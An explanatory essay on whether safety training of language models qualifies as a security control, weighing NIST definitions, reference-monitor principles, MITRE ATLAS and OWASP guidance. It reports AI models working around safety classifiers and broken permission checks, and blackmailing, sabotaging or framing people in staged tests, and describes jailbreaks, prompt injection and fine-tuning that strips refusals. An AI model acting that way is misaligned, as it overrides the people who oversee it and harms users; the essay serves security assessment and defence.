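# Should behavioral alignment training ever count as a security control?

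## What safety training is and what it is asked to prevent

Safety training, also called behavioral alignment training, is the stage of training that makes a language model more likely to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. It comes after the model has learned to write. Refusals are its most familiar result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both count this training among the safeguards on their systems.

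People disagree about whether safety training should count as a *security control*, which is, roughly, a safeguard prescribed to meet a stated security requirement and that an assessor can check is working. Some argue that safety training qualifies because it measurably lowers how often attacks succeed, and no control stops every attack. Others argue that it doesn't qualify because it only makes a forbidden output improbable, and an attacker can keep searching for inputs on which the training fails.

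### From predicting text to refusing

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can therefore give different replies to the same question.

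A language model turns text into probabilities using billions of stored numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. What the model has learned about chemistry and its tendency to decline certain chemistry questions are both spread through these numbers, not stored in separate lists of facts and rules.

Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, a developer repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue a ransom note as easily as a recipe, and has no particular tendency to decline anything. Much of safety training is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In the simplest version, the developer collects requests, pairs each with a good reply (a refusal, where the request is dangerous),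 and trains the model to give those replies more probability.

Another method relies on preferences. Raters, who may be people or other models, compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those marks. In the next step, called reinforcement learning, the original model writes replies, the second model scores them, and the developer adjusts the original model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

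Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it reorganized around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Such documents can guide the raters, supply training text, or give the model something to reason about. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before replying, and says this reasoning helps them follow the specific policies it has set.

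Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes pretraining followed by post-training toward the values in the constitution, with paid workers choosing between replies and trying to make the model misbehave. Version 5.2 followed in November, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the account of training. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes the steps in more detail. The model first trains on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text, some of them about the constitution and some of them stories about AIs that behave well. It then trains on example conversations in which the assistant answers difficult questions and explains its reasons, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on a varied set of practice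 tasks. When Anthropic published the constitution, it warned that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals."

A made-up request shows what such training changes. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbor's locked car without the key, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that before safety training the model starts to comply 90% of the time, and that its instructions, when it does comply, are right 80% of the time. The chance that the user gets working instructions is the product of the two:

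0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

After safety training the model starts to comply only 1% of the time:

0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008

The first factor has fallen sharply, but the second hasn't changed, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that it would. Training acts on the example replies and on the replies the model produces during training. Once nearly all of those are refusals, the text that would have followed a compliant opening rarely appears, so training does little to make that text less likely after such an opening.

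If each request has an eight-in-a-thousand chance of producing working instructions, a user who sends the same request 100 times has about a 55% chance of getting them at least once, assuming the tries are independent. Rewording the request may work even better. If an unusual phrasing falls outside what the training covered, the chance of compliance might climb back to 50%, and the chance of working instructions to 40% per try. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or its safeguards to allow what they were meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

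Some evidence from real models suggests that the knowledge survives safety training. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and used the Mythos 5.1 version to test how well the model could run an influence campaign. That such a version exists suggests that dangerous ability comes from other parts of training, though it does not show whether the refusing version still has that ability. A successful jailbreak is more direct evidence, because if a reworded prompt draws out an answer that the prompt does not contain, the weights must have held that answer.

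### Training and classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes classifiers from training a model to decline requests, though the two can look identical to a user. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it acknowledges that users experience these blocks as the model refusing.

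The difference matters in a security assessment because safety training changes the weights and so goes wherever they go, while a classifier sits outside them. The developer can retrain the classifier or make it stricter without changing the main model, but anyone who runs the main model alone runs it without the classifier. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, still shared identical weights in November 2026, but Fable, the product for general use, had additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

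Common terms blur the distinction between safety training and other protections. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), a news report, uses "guardrails" for the contents of Claude's earlier constitution, which is used in training. Anthropic has used the same word for the whole set of safeguards that it lets government testers examine before a release. "Safeguards" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's September system card at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but it also reports that the model refuses malicious requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models, so "no safeguards" there cannot mean no safety training.

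In its description of the work leading up to its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse as separate layers, but these layers can interact. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI trained the model to decline a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Something outside the model determines when this stricter trained behavior applies.

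### Three jobs

Developers ask safety training to prevent three kinds of harm, which differ in who is trying to cause it.

The oldest job of safety training is to stop users from obtaining dangerous help. Here the user is the attacker, and the model should decline or answer only the harmless part. Many dangerous requests look like innocent ones. For example, a locksmith and a thief may ask the same question about opening a car door. A developer can always get a model to refuse more dangerous requests by making it refuse more innocent ones too, so a refusal rate means little without the rate of wrongly declined requests. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

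A model that acts for a user, such as by reading their mail or browsing the web, faces prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in text the model reads during its task. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this form indirect prompt injection, and uses "prompt injection" for any case in which a model or application treats attacker-controlled content as instructions. The victim here is the user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Forwarding email is an ordinary act, so a habit of declining dangerous topics doesn't help. The model has to recognize that the instruction didn't come from the user and continue with the summary.

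The remaining job is to prevent harm that involves no attacker. A model with access to tools may do something harmful that nobody requested, usually while trying to finish a task. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. OpenAI views alignment, meaning what training has made the model inclined to do, as the "primary lever" against this behavior, with monitoring as an additional layer. It relies less on training to prevent cyber abuse, where trained refusals are one layer among several.

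Kutasov and colleagues studied this third job in staged scenarios that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the researchers regenerated the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. A different dataset, in which the *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well as that larger set and was roughly one twenty-eighth the size.

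The researchers attribute the original failure to a gap in the safety data, which for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They hypothesize that where safety training is sparse, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers also warn against reading too much into a low failure rate, which may show only that the test resembled the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but in situations far from those it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

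Success at preventing one kind of failure is poor evidence of success at preventing another. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model to date on an external test of prompt injection, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. A claim that a model is "safer" therefore needs to specify the kind of failure. Developers measure these separately. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has distinct sections for harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment.

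### What the attacker can reach

How well the training holds also depends on attacker access, meaning what an attacker can do to the model.

| Access | What the attacker does | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts | Types requests, reads the replies, tries again | Anyone with an account |
| Plant text | Puts instructions in a web page, email or file that the model later reads for someone else | Anyone who can publish a page or send a message |
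| Fine-tune | Supplies examples for further training, then uses the altered model | Customers of a developer's fine-tuning service |
| Hold the weights | Runs the model on their own machines and changes it at will | Anyone, if the developer has published the weights; otherwise an insider or a thief |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide attackers more finely, into seven types, including people who poison the original training data and people who tamper with software in the supply chain. Their table has no row for someone who simply holds the weights, although they list "white-box access", a view of the model's internals, among attacker capabilities. The table matches each attacker with relevant defenses, and refusal training appears only in the row for the ordinary user who sends prompts. For planted text, they list measures such as labeling where content came from and limiting the model's permissions.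 The table summarizes other people's research and includes no new tests, but it shows where two specialists expect refusal training to help. They add that a real attacker may combine roles, for instance by starting as a user and then poisoning a public web page for the model to find.

The kinds of access people have to a model depend largely on how the developer releases it. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users reach it through a website or an API. The developer can use classifiers to screen the model's inputs and outputs, keep logs, close accounts, replace the model quickly, and decide whether to offer fine-tuning.

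Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can publish a classifier with the model, but cannot make anyone run the classifier or recall copies that have already been downloaded. Safety training is therefore the only safeguard certain to come with the weights, and the person it is meant to restrain can retrain the model.

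## What a security control has to show

Whether safety training counts as a security control depends partly on how strict a standard the assessor applies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines security controls broadly enough to include both locked doors and staff training. Designers of secure operating systems use a much stricter standard, the reference monitor, which is a mechanism that can resist a hostile user by itself. Safety training fits NIST's definition fairly well but falls far short of the reference monitor standard.

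### NIST's definition

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalog of controls that are mandatory for US federal information systems and optional for everyone else. NIST published the current revision in 2020 and made minor additions in August 2025. The catalog defines security controls as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, and that manage security risk. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the information, integrity means that only authorized people can change it, and availability means that it is there when they need it. An organization works out its security requirements from laws, policies, standards and the needs of its work, then picks controls to meet those requirements.

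Resisting hostile instructions fits this definition well. If an email assistant obeys a stranger's planted instruction to forward the inbox, the user's mail is no longer confidential, and if it obeys one to delete files, their integrity and availability are lost. Preventing unintended harm also fits, because the definition doesn't mention attackers. A model that works around a broken permission check, as Anthropic occasionally found Mythos 5.1 doing, threatens the same properties an intruder would.

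Refusing a weapons question fits the definition poorly. Suppose a user talks a hosted model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The user hasn't read anyone's files, nothing in the system has changed, and the service is still running. The people in danger are outside the system. Much of the model's dangerous knowledge probably came from public text, and the weights don't keep it in a separate place where a rule could restrict access to it, so an assessor would have a weak case for making refusal fit by treating that knowledge as confidential information that most users aren't authorized to read.

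NIST's glossary entry for *security control* also includes looser definitions from its other publications. One defines a control as any mechanism designed to address needs that a set of security requirements specifies. Under that definition, a developer that writes "the model must not help users make weapons" into its security requirements could call refusal training a control. An assessor therefore learns little from the label, and more from asking what the requirement is and whether anyone can check that the training meets it.

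NIST's companion guide for that kind of checking is SP 800-53A. In the description accompanying the draft, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), NIST wrote that assessors should determine how far controls are implemented correctly, operating as intended and producing the desired outcome. NIST (2022) released the final version the following January.

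Checking a firewall's implementation is fairly simple because the assessor can compare the rules loaded into the device with the rules the organization approved. Safety training leaves no such list of rules in the weights. An assessor can use records to confirm that the developer ran the training and that it produced the deployed weights, but can't read the weights to see whether the model learned what the training was meant to teach.

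Behavioral alignment training does better on the requirement that a control operate as intended. Testers can send the model thousands of dangerous and harmless requests and count how many of each it declines. The counts are evidence of how the model handles requests similar to those in the test.

How the organization words the requirement determines the desired outcome and whether testing can confirm it. An assessor can test whether a model declines at least 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests and answers at least 95% of a matching harmless set. But if the requirement is that no user can obtain working instructions for a nerve agent, no practical amount of testing will show that the model meets it.

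A little arithmetic shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous prompts in a test. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3% per prompt, because a model that fails that often would get through the whole test about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts on such a model has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This figure assumes that the attacker draws prompts from the same pool as the testers, but a real attacker looks for prompts the testers didn't think of.

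A safeguard that does poorly on one of these questions can still be called a control. When NIST announced the draft guide, it warned against treating assessments as "simple pass/fail results". The assessment step in NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* ends with reports, repairs to deficient controls and a plan for the remaining work. An assessor who follows NIST can therefore list safety training as a control and record that the evidence for it is weak.

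### The reference monitor

In 1972 a study panel for the US Air Force faced a problem similar to the one chatbots pose. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and some of them could write and run their own programs. Defenses against outsiders could not stop a malicious user who already had an account. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a list of what each user may do every time that user's program tries to use data, a device or another program.

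Suppose Ana may read the staff schedule but not the payroll file. When her program requests the payroll file, the reference monitor looks up her permissions for that file, finds none and blocks the request. The wording of the request and any reasons included in it don't affect the decision.

The mechanism must meet three requirements. It must always be invoked, so that no program can access anything without a check. It must be tamperproof. It must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

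Safety training looks strongest on the requirement that a security control always run. The trained weights produce every token, so a user of a hosted model can't get a reply that bypasses them. But this only guarantees that the model as a whole runs, and it has no separate step that checks whether a user is allowed a given answer. If an odd phrasing doesn't trigger the trained tendency to refuse, the model answers.

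How well safety training resists tampering depends on the attacker's access. It fails against anyone who holds the weights, because they can retrain the model. A user of a hosted model can't edit the weights, which gives some protection. But the user's text, and any text an attacker has planted in a web page, enters the same calculation that determines whether the model refuses. Jailbreaks often work by including an argument for complying, and Ana's program has no such way to influence the reference monitor.

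Safety training most clearly fails the size requirement, because nobody can analyze all of a model's billions of weights or test every input. A team's failed attempts to break in show only that it didn't find a flaw in the time it had.

Three years after the Air Force study, Saltzer and Schroeder collected the design principles learned from experience with such systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of complete mediation, the system should check every access to every object, which is close to the "always invoked" requirement. They drew two conclusions from it that are relevant to language models. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and designers should be wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

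A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and has to infer from that text which parts to obey. Safety training can make this inference more accurate, but not foolproof. Training may also do little to stop a reply that has already begun to comply, so refusal can amount to a single check at the start of the reply.

Fail-safe defaults are an even harder test. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a store's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. Safety training instead teaches exceptions to a model that would otherwise continue almost any text. The model is likely to help with requests that the exceptions don't cover.

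Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that a mistake in a system that grants explicit permission usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly. If the system lists exclusions instead, a mistake usually lets someone in and may go unnoticed in normal use. Language models have the same asymmetry. People complain when a chatbot won't tell them how to kill weeds, but someone who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it.

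Safety training does better when judged by work factor, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder took from physical security. It compares the resources needed to defeat a protection with those the attacker has. A four-letter password has 26^4, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need 26 days to try them all, while a program making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the principle carried over well to computers, because defeating many protections means finding a mistake, and nobody can calculate in advance how long that will take.

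Searching for a jailbreak is somewhat like guessing a password. Attackers try things until something works, and researchers can measure how long that takes. If safety training increases the time needed from one minute to 40 hours of skilled work, many attackers will give up. This is probably the best argument for safety training based on any of the older security principles. But a guessed password opens only one account, while the next person may need only a few seconds to paste a universal jailbreak that took 40 hours to find.

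### The case for counting it

The best argument for calling safety training a control is that NIST already counts safeguards with the same weaknesses as controls. SP 800-53 includes a family of controls for awareness and training, which covers teaching employees to recognize attacks. It also lists protection against malicious software and spam. A statistical spam filter misses some spam and blocks some real mail, and nobody can prove that it will catch the next spam message. The catalog lists the reference monitor as a separate control, so NIST evidently didn't intend it as a standard that every other control must meet.

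In the current revision, NIST focused the control statements on outcomes by removing the words that specified whether a system or an organization had to satisfy each one. This also helps the case for counting alignment training as a control, since a safeguard isn't disqualified for consisting of trained behavior instead of a written procedure or a conventional program.

Supporters can add that no control is perfect. When Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, break-in exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could get at information they weren't supposed to have. Some limits apply even to a gatekeeper outside the model. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI writes and must decide whether to run it, and proves that no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program and no unsafe ones.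 For example, a program might search for a solution to a mathematical puzzle and do something forbidden if it finds one. That program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no method of checking can establish that for every puzzle.

That proof helps the case for safety training less than it first appears, because Pérez-Acle also shows that the gatekeeper can keep a checkable list containing every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list will omit some safe programs, which the gatekeeper will then refuse. Its unavoidable mistakes can therefore all be wrongful refusals, which is the purpose of fail-safe defaults. Models with safety training wrongly refuse some requests and wrongly allow others, and an attacker needs only the second kind of mistake.

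The comparison with staff training is worth examining because researchers have measured how well such training works. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed a randomized experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight monthly rounds in 2023, the hospital system sent 19,789 employees simulated phishing emails, which imitate real attempts to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password.

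The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of roughly 3,950 people. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page. The pages were either static or interactive, and either general or specific to the email containing the link. In the control group, people who clicked saw an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing. The hospital sent ten different emails in four different orders within each group, so that differences in difficulty between months wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of training.

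Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (confidence interval about 5% to 14%), after adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures. They found no significant link between clicking and how recently someone had taken the hospital's required annual security course.

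The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy, and one of the trained groups clicked on that email slightly more often than the control group. Training did help with an email about a login problem, which 3.4% of the control group clicked on, compared with about 1% of the trained groups. By the end of the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% in the first month.

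One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees finished only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who received one but did not complete it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish, but completing the static version brought no such benefit, which is some evidence against that explanation.

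The study covered one employer and measured clicks rather than actual break-ins. It still weakens the argument from staff training, because it shows that a safeguard can be in NIST's catalog and have a measurable benefit, yet leave most of an organization open to a patient attacker. If safety training is a control in the same sense as the hospital's phishing training, an assessor shouldn't rely on it for much.

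The researchers similarly recommended that hospitals shift effort to technical measures such as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct web domain, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Such a password manager checks the site's address every time and withholds the password from a fake site, even if a phishing email has fooled the employee.

### Where a model differs from a workforce

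In some respects, training works better on a model than on a hospital employee. An employee can close the training page after ten seconds, but every copy of a model gets all of the training. When the developer finds a weakness, it can retrain the model and replace every copy it hosts. The measured effects can also be much larger, as they were in Kutasov and colleagues' staged scenarios, though nobody in those scenarios was searching for a way around the training.

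The differences that favor the attacker seem more important. Employees make largely separate judgments, so an email that fools a nurse may not fool an accountant, who can then warn the nurse. Copies of a model with the same weights and instructions are identical, so a jailbreak that works reliably on one should work on all of them, for every customer, until the developer changes something.

Attackers can also practice on a model. Someone with a chatbot account can try 500 phrasings in an afternoon, or have a program try them, and learn from each reply. Each hospital employee received one test email a month, and a criminal who sent one nurse 500 emails in an afternoon would probably attract attention. A developer that hosts the model may also notice the attempts and close the account, but if the weights are public, the attacker can practice offline without anyone knowing.

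The email study gives a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from such freedom. With only ten emails to choose from, an attacker who switched from the Outlook email to the vacation email raised the success rate about 17-fold. Training never had an effect close to that size.

### The case against

In *Security practices in AI development* (2025), Petr Spelda and Vit Stritecky, security researchers at Charles University in Prague, reject the idea that behavioral alignment training can provide safety guarantees. They describe training on human preferences as a way of adapting a model to a domain, such as following instructions. They argue that a developer who treated it as a safety procedure would have to believe that the raters' preferences are enough to remove every unsafe capability the model learned in pretraining.

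They give several reasons for doubting that. Raters are inconsistent, and sometimes confused or malicious. The model that learns to predict their preferences may generalize incorrectly from them. And a model trained on so much text has more harmful capabilities than anyone can list.

They argue that testing can't make up the difference, using an argument from software engineering. A program takes different routes through its code depending on its inputs, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions give more than a billion routes (2^30). Testers can try only a sample, and to predict how the program behaves on the rest, they must assume how its errors are distributed, which they don't know. Testing a language model on a sample of prompts has the same problem.

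One objection is that this argument also applies to nearly all software, which organizations still use to protect themselves. The requirement that a reference monitor be small partly answers this. Engineers can't test every route through an operating system, so they try to put the decisions that matter for security into a part they can examine thoroughly. Nobody knows how to do that with a model's trained refusals. But the objection is right about the word "control", because NIST's definition doesn't require the guarantees that Spelda and Stritecky show safety training can't provide.

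A second argument is that the safeguard must sit outside the model. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *The Fable Recall Puts the Spotlight in the Wrong Place*, say that refusals were never a security boundary because they are "statistical, not enforced", and cite a mathematical proof that some input will always get past any finite set of guardrails. They add that a model can't guard itself, because the attacker controls the text it would have to police. The protection therefore has to sit between the model and the files, tools and passwords it can reach. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection of that kind, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the argument about location doesn't depend on their product, and follows from the old requirement that the mechanism be tamperproof.

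The argument that a model's refusals can't be a security control because they are probabilistic is weaker if outside controls may be probabilistic too, as its proponents allow. If a probabilistic filter can be a control, being probabilistic doesn't disqualify a refusal. Moving a safeguard outside the model also doesn't entirely remove it from the attacker's influence, since even a spam filter has to read what the spammer wrote.

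The stronger reason for caution is that a fooled assistant can do more damage than a fooled spam filter. The filter delivers one bad email, but the assistant may have the user's passwords, and it will use them for the attacker unless something else stops it. A check outside the model, such as a rule that the assistant may send mail only to addresses the user has approved, still applies after the model has made a mistake.

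### Three grades

Microsoft draws similar distinctions when it decides which of the ways around Windows protections that researchers report it will fix with a security update. Under its published criteria, last revised in October 2024, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance if the reported problem breaks the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, by default, it leaves the problem to be considered for a later version.

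Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data that have different levels of trust. For instance, one user of a Windows computer shouldn't be able to read another user's data without authorization, and Microsoft promises to fix serious flaws that let this happen. It makes the same promise for features, such as disk encryption, that it expects to resist a specific threat without built-in exceptions.

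Defense-in-depth features don't carry that promise, because they may have limitations by design. For example, Windows places parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses so that an attacker who finds a flaw doesn't know which address to target. A good guess or a leaked address can defeat this. Microsoft reasons that bypassing such a feature poses no direct risk, since the attacker still needs a flaw in a security boundary or some other way in. It still improves many of these features and pays researchers for finding bypasses of some.

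Safety training needs a third grade as well, for cases in which it protects against nothing that the attacker in question would actually do.

| Grade | What the assessor may rely on | What a bypass means |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The safeguard stops this attacker by itself | A flaw that the owner must fix |
| Defense-in-depth measure | The safeguard makes this attack harder, and something else limits the damage when it fails | An expected event, and a reason to check how much harder the attack really is |
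| No credit | Nothing | Nothing new, because the system should already be safe enough without it |

An assessor should give a separate grade for each attacker and each kind of harm, because one model's grade can vary between them. Safety training can't meet the reference monitor requirements for a boundary against anyone who chooses some of the text the model reads. It might still count as a defense-in-depth measure against that person if tests show that it makes attacks harder and another layer is likely to hold when the training fails.

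Microsoft doesn't treat the separation between a Windows administrator and the core of the operating system as a security boundary, because an administrator controls the machine and can turn its protections off. Someone who holds a model's weights has much the same control over its safety training.

Microsoft also makes no promise to fix Shielded Virtual Machines, which are meant to protect data from a malicious administrator, because they depend on other protections that it doesn't promise to fix. The same rule works well for AI systems. Suppose a developer adds a confirmation step to an email assistant but lets the assistant decide which messages are risky enough to need it. An injected instruction that fools the assistant may also make it skip the confirmation, so the step deserves no higher grade than the training it depends on. The step could earn a grade of its own if ordinary software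 triggered it before every message to a new address.

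## How standards and model cards describe refusal training

A developer that wants an assessor to give it credit for safety training usually cites published standards and the test results in its system card or model card, the report it publishes alongside a model. Several standards recommend safety training, but none treats it as enough to stop an attacker.

### Recommended, but in combination

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of the techniques attackers use against AI systems and ways to counter them. Version 2026.07 lists "Generative AI Model Alignment" as a mitigation and describes it as training or fine-tuning a model to guide its output toward human values, goals or principles. A developer can therefore truthfully write that ATLAS lists safety training as a mitigation.

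But MITRE adds that alignment "should be used in combination with" guidelines and guardrails. Guidelines are written instructions to the model, such as a system prompt, which an application's operator places before the user's messages. Guardrails are filters, permission checks and similar safeguards that sit between the model and its users and tools.

MITRE calls guardrails "safety controls" but doesn't use the word "control" for alignment. The difference may be an accident of drafting, since the catalog lists both as mitigations. MITRE's reasons for recommending alignment are more informative. It links alignment to nine attack techniques and gives exactly the same reason for five of them, that alignment can guide a model "away from unsafe prompts and responses". Those five are prompt injection, jailbreaks, misuse of an agent's tools, system prompt extraction, and data leaks.

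This reason explains refusals of weapons questions well, because the request itself is unsafe. It explains much less about prompt injection, where the planted instruction may look ordinary and the model has to identify who wrote it. A developer that cites ATLAS for protection against prompt injection still needs to show that its training taught the model to identify the source of an instruction.

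MITRE also uses weaker verbs for alignment than for some other mitigations. It says alignment can "improve" safety or "reduce the likelihood" of harmful output, while requiring a person to confirm an agent's actions can "prevent" an attacker from running tools automatically. None of these entries includes a measured effect. A citation to ATLAS therefore supports the claim that safety training is relevant to an attack, but not claims about how often the training works.

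MITRE's entry is least convincing on fine-tuning. One of the nine techniques is an attacker acquiring a generative model to use as a tool, and here MITRE recommends aligning models to resist attempts to remove their safety behavior. It also warns that fine-tuning "can remove previously learned alignments", and asks anyone who fine-tunes a model to plan to test the result. MITRE seems to have written the warning for well-meaning developers, but an attacker can fine-tune a model too. An assessor of an open-weight model shouldn't accept the recommendation as evidence that the safety training will survive fine-tuning.

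The clearest statement about safety training is in *General controls*, a page of the AI Exchange guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project). OWASP calls alignment "a probabilistic, model-internal control", and says that where the risk is high or regulation applies, developers must add deterministic mechanisms outside the model. A deterministic mechanism always makes the same decision given the same facts. For example, an email assistant whose account can only read mail can't send any, however persuasive the message it has just read.

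OWASP accepts the word "control" for refusal training but says the training isn't enough by itself where failure would be serious. It credits training on many examples of wanted and unwanted behavior with conveying a boundary too complicated to write down as rules, and with letting the model apply its own judgment to cases nobody anticipated. But it also says that a model may learn the boundary imperfectly, that attackers can manipulate it, and that the boundary may change after training ends. A developer that discovers a new kind of misuse may be able to change a filter the same day, but updating the model's weights to address it requires more training.

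OWASP's definition of "alignment" covers system prompts as well as training, so an assessor should check what a developer means when it says it has implemented OWASP's alignment control. One of OWASP's lists also includes content filters, although the same page elsewhere treats those as external. A developer that has written a careful system prompt but done no safety training of its own could claim to have implemented part of the control. Yet OWASP says in its advice on agents that "Policies in system prompts are not enforceable controls."

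OWASP also publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks risks to software built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on August 3. The security company Invicti quotes a line from it in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026): "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP considers it most effective to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

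A developer might read the numbers behind the ranking more favorably. OWASP combined a practitioner vote, weighted at three-quarters, with data on 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

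That may be right, but the incident count could also be low because attackers rarely try prompt injection, or because victims don't notice or report it. Even if defenses explain the low count, the data don't separate the effect of safety training from that of restricted permissions, filters or human approval. A small number of recorded incidents is therefore poor evidence that a particular model's training works.

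### Safety measure or security measure

Standards bodies also differ on whether refusal training belongs under security. OWASP labels alignment an "AI engineer control" and limits on a model's permissions an "information security control". The label affects who checks the safeguard. If a company's procedures leave that check to the people who build the model, its security team may never examine the model's refusals.

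The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, similarly separates safety mitigations from security mitigations. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it lists fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a *safety* mitigation. A separate commitment covers *security* mitigations and mainly concerns theft or unauthorized release of the weights.

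Even when refusal training is classified as a safety measure, the code requires it to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. The code also requires a developer to take account of how it releases the model. If a company has signed the code, an assessor can reasonably ask for its test results against both kinds of attack, and why refusal training is an appropriate mitigation for a model whose weights anyone can download.

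ETSI, a European standards organization, published its baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later made them a European standard, EN 304 223. The baseline has 13 principles, on matters such as assessing threats, protecting assets, securing the supply chain, testing and monitoring. None covers training a model to refuse requests, so conformity isn't evidence that a model will refuse any request, though it may show that the developer looks after its systems well.

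NIST may eventually give safety training a more definite place in SP 800-53, its catalog of controls. It is writing overlays, which are selections of those controls adapted to particular kinds of systems. On October 20, 2026, NIST changed the project's title from *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST hasn't altered its earlier documents, so an assessor will find the project under both names.

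NIST has proposed overlays for five use cases but hasn't issued the one for language-model assistants. A discussion draft that NIST (2026) circulated in January covers predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. A developer therefore can't yet claim that its refusal training satisfies the language-model overlay.

NIST says the overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "information and users". Training a model against planted instructions should fit that focus easily, but training it to refuse to give weapons advice fits no better than it does under NIST's general definition of a security control.

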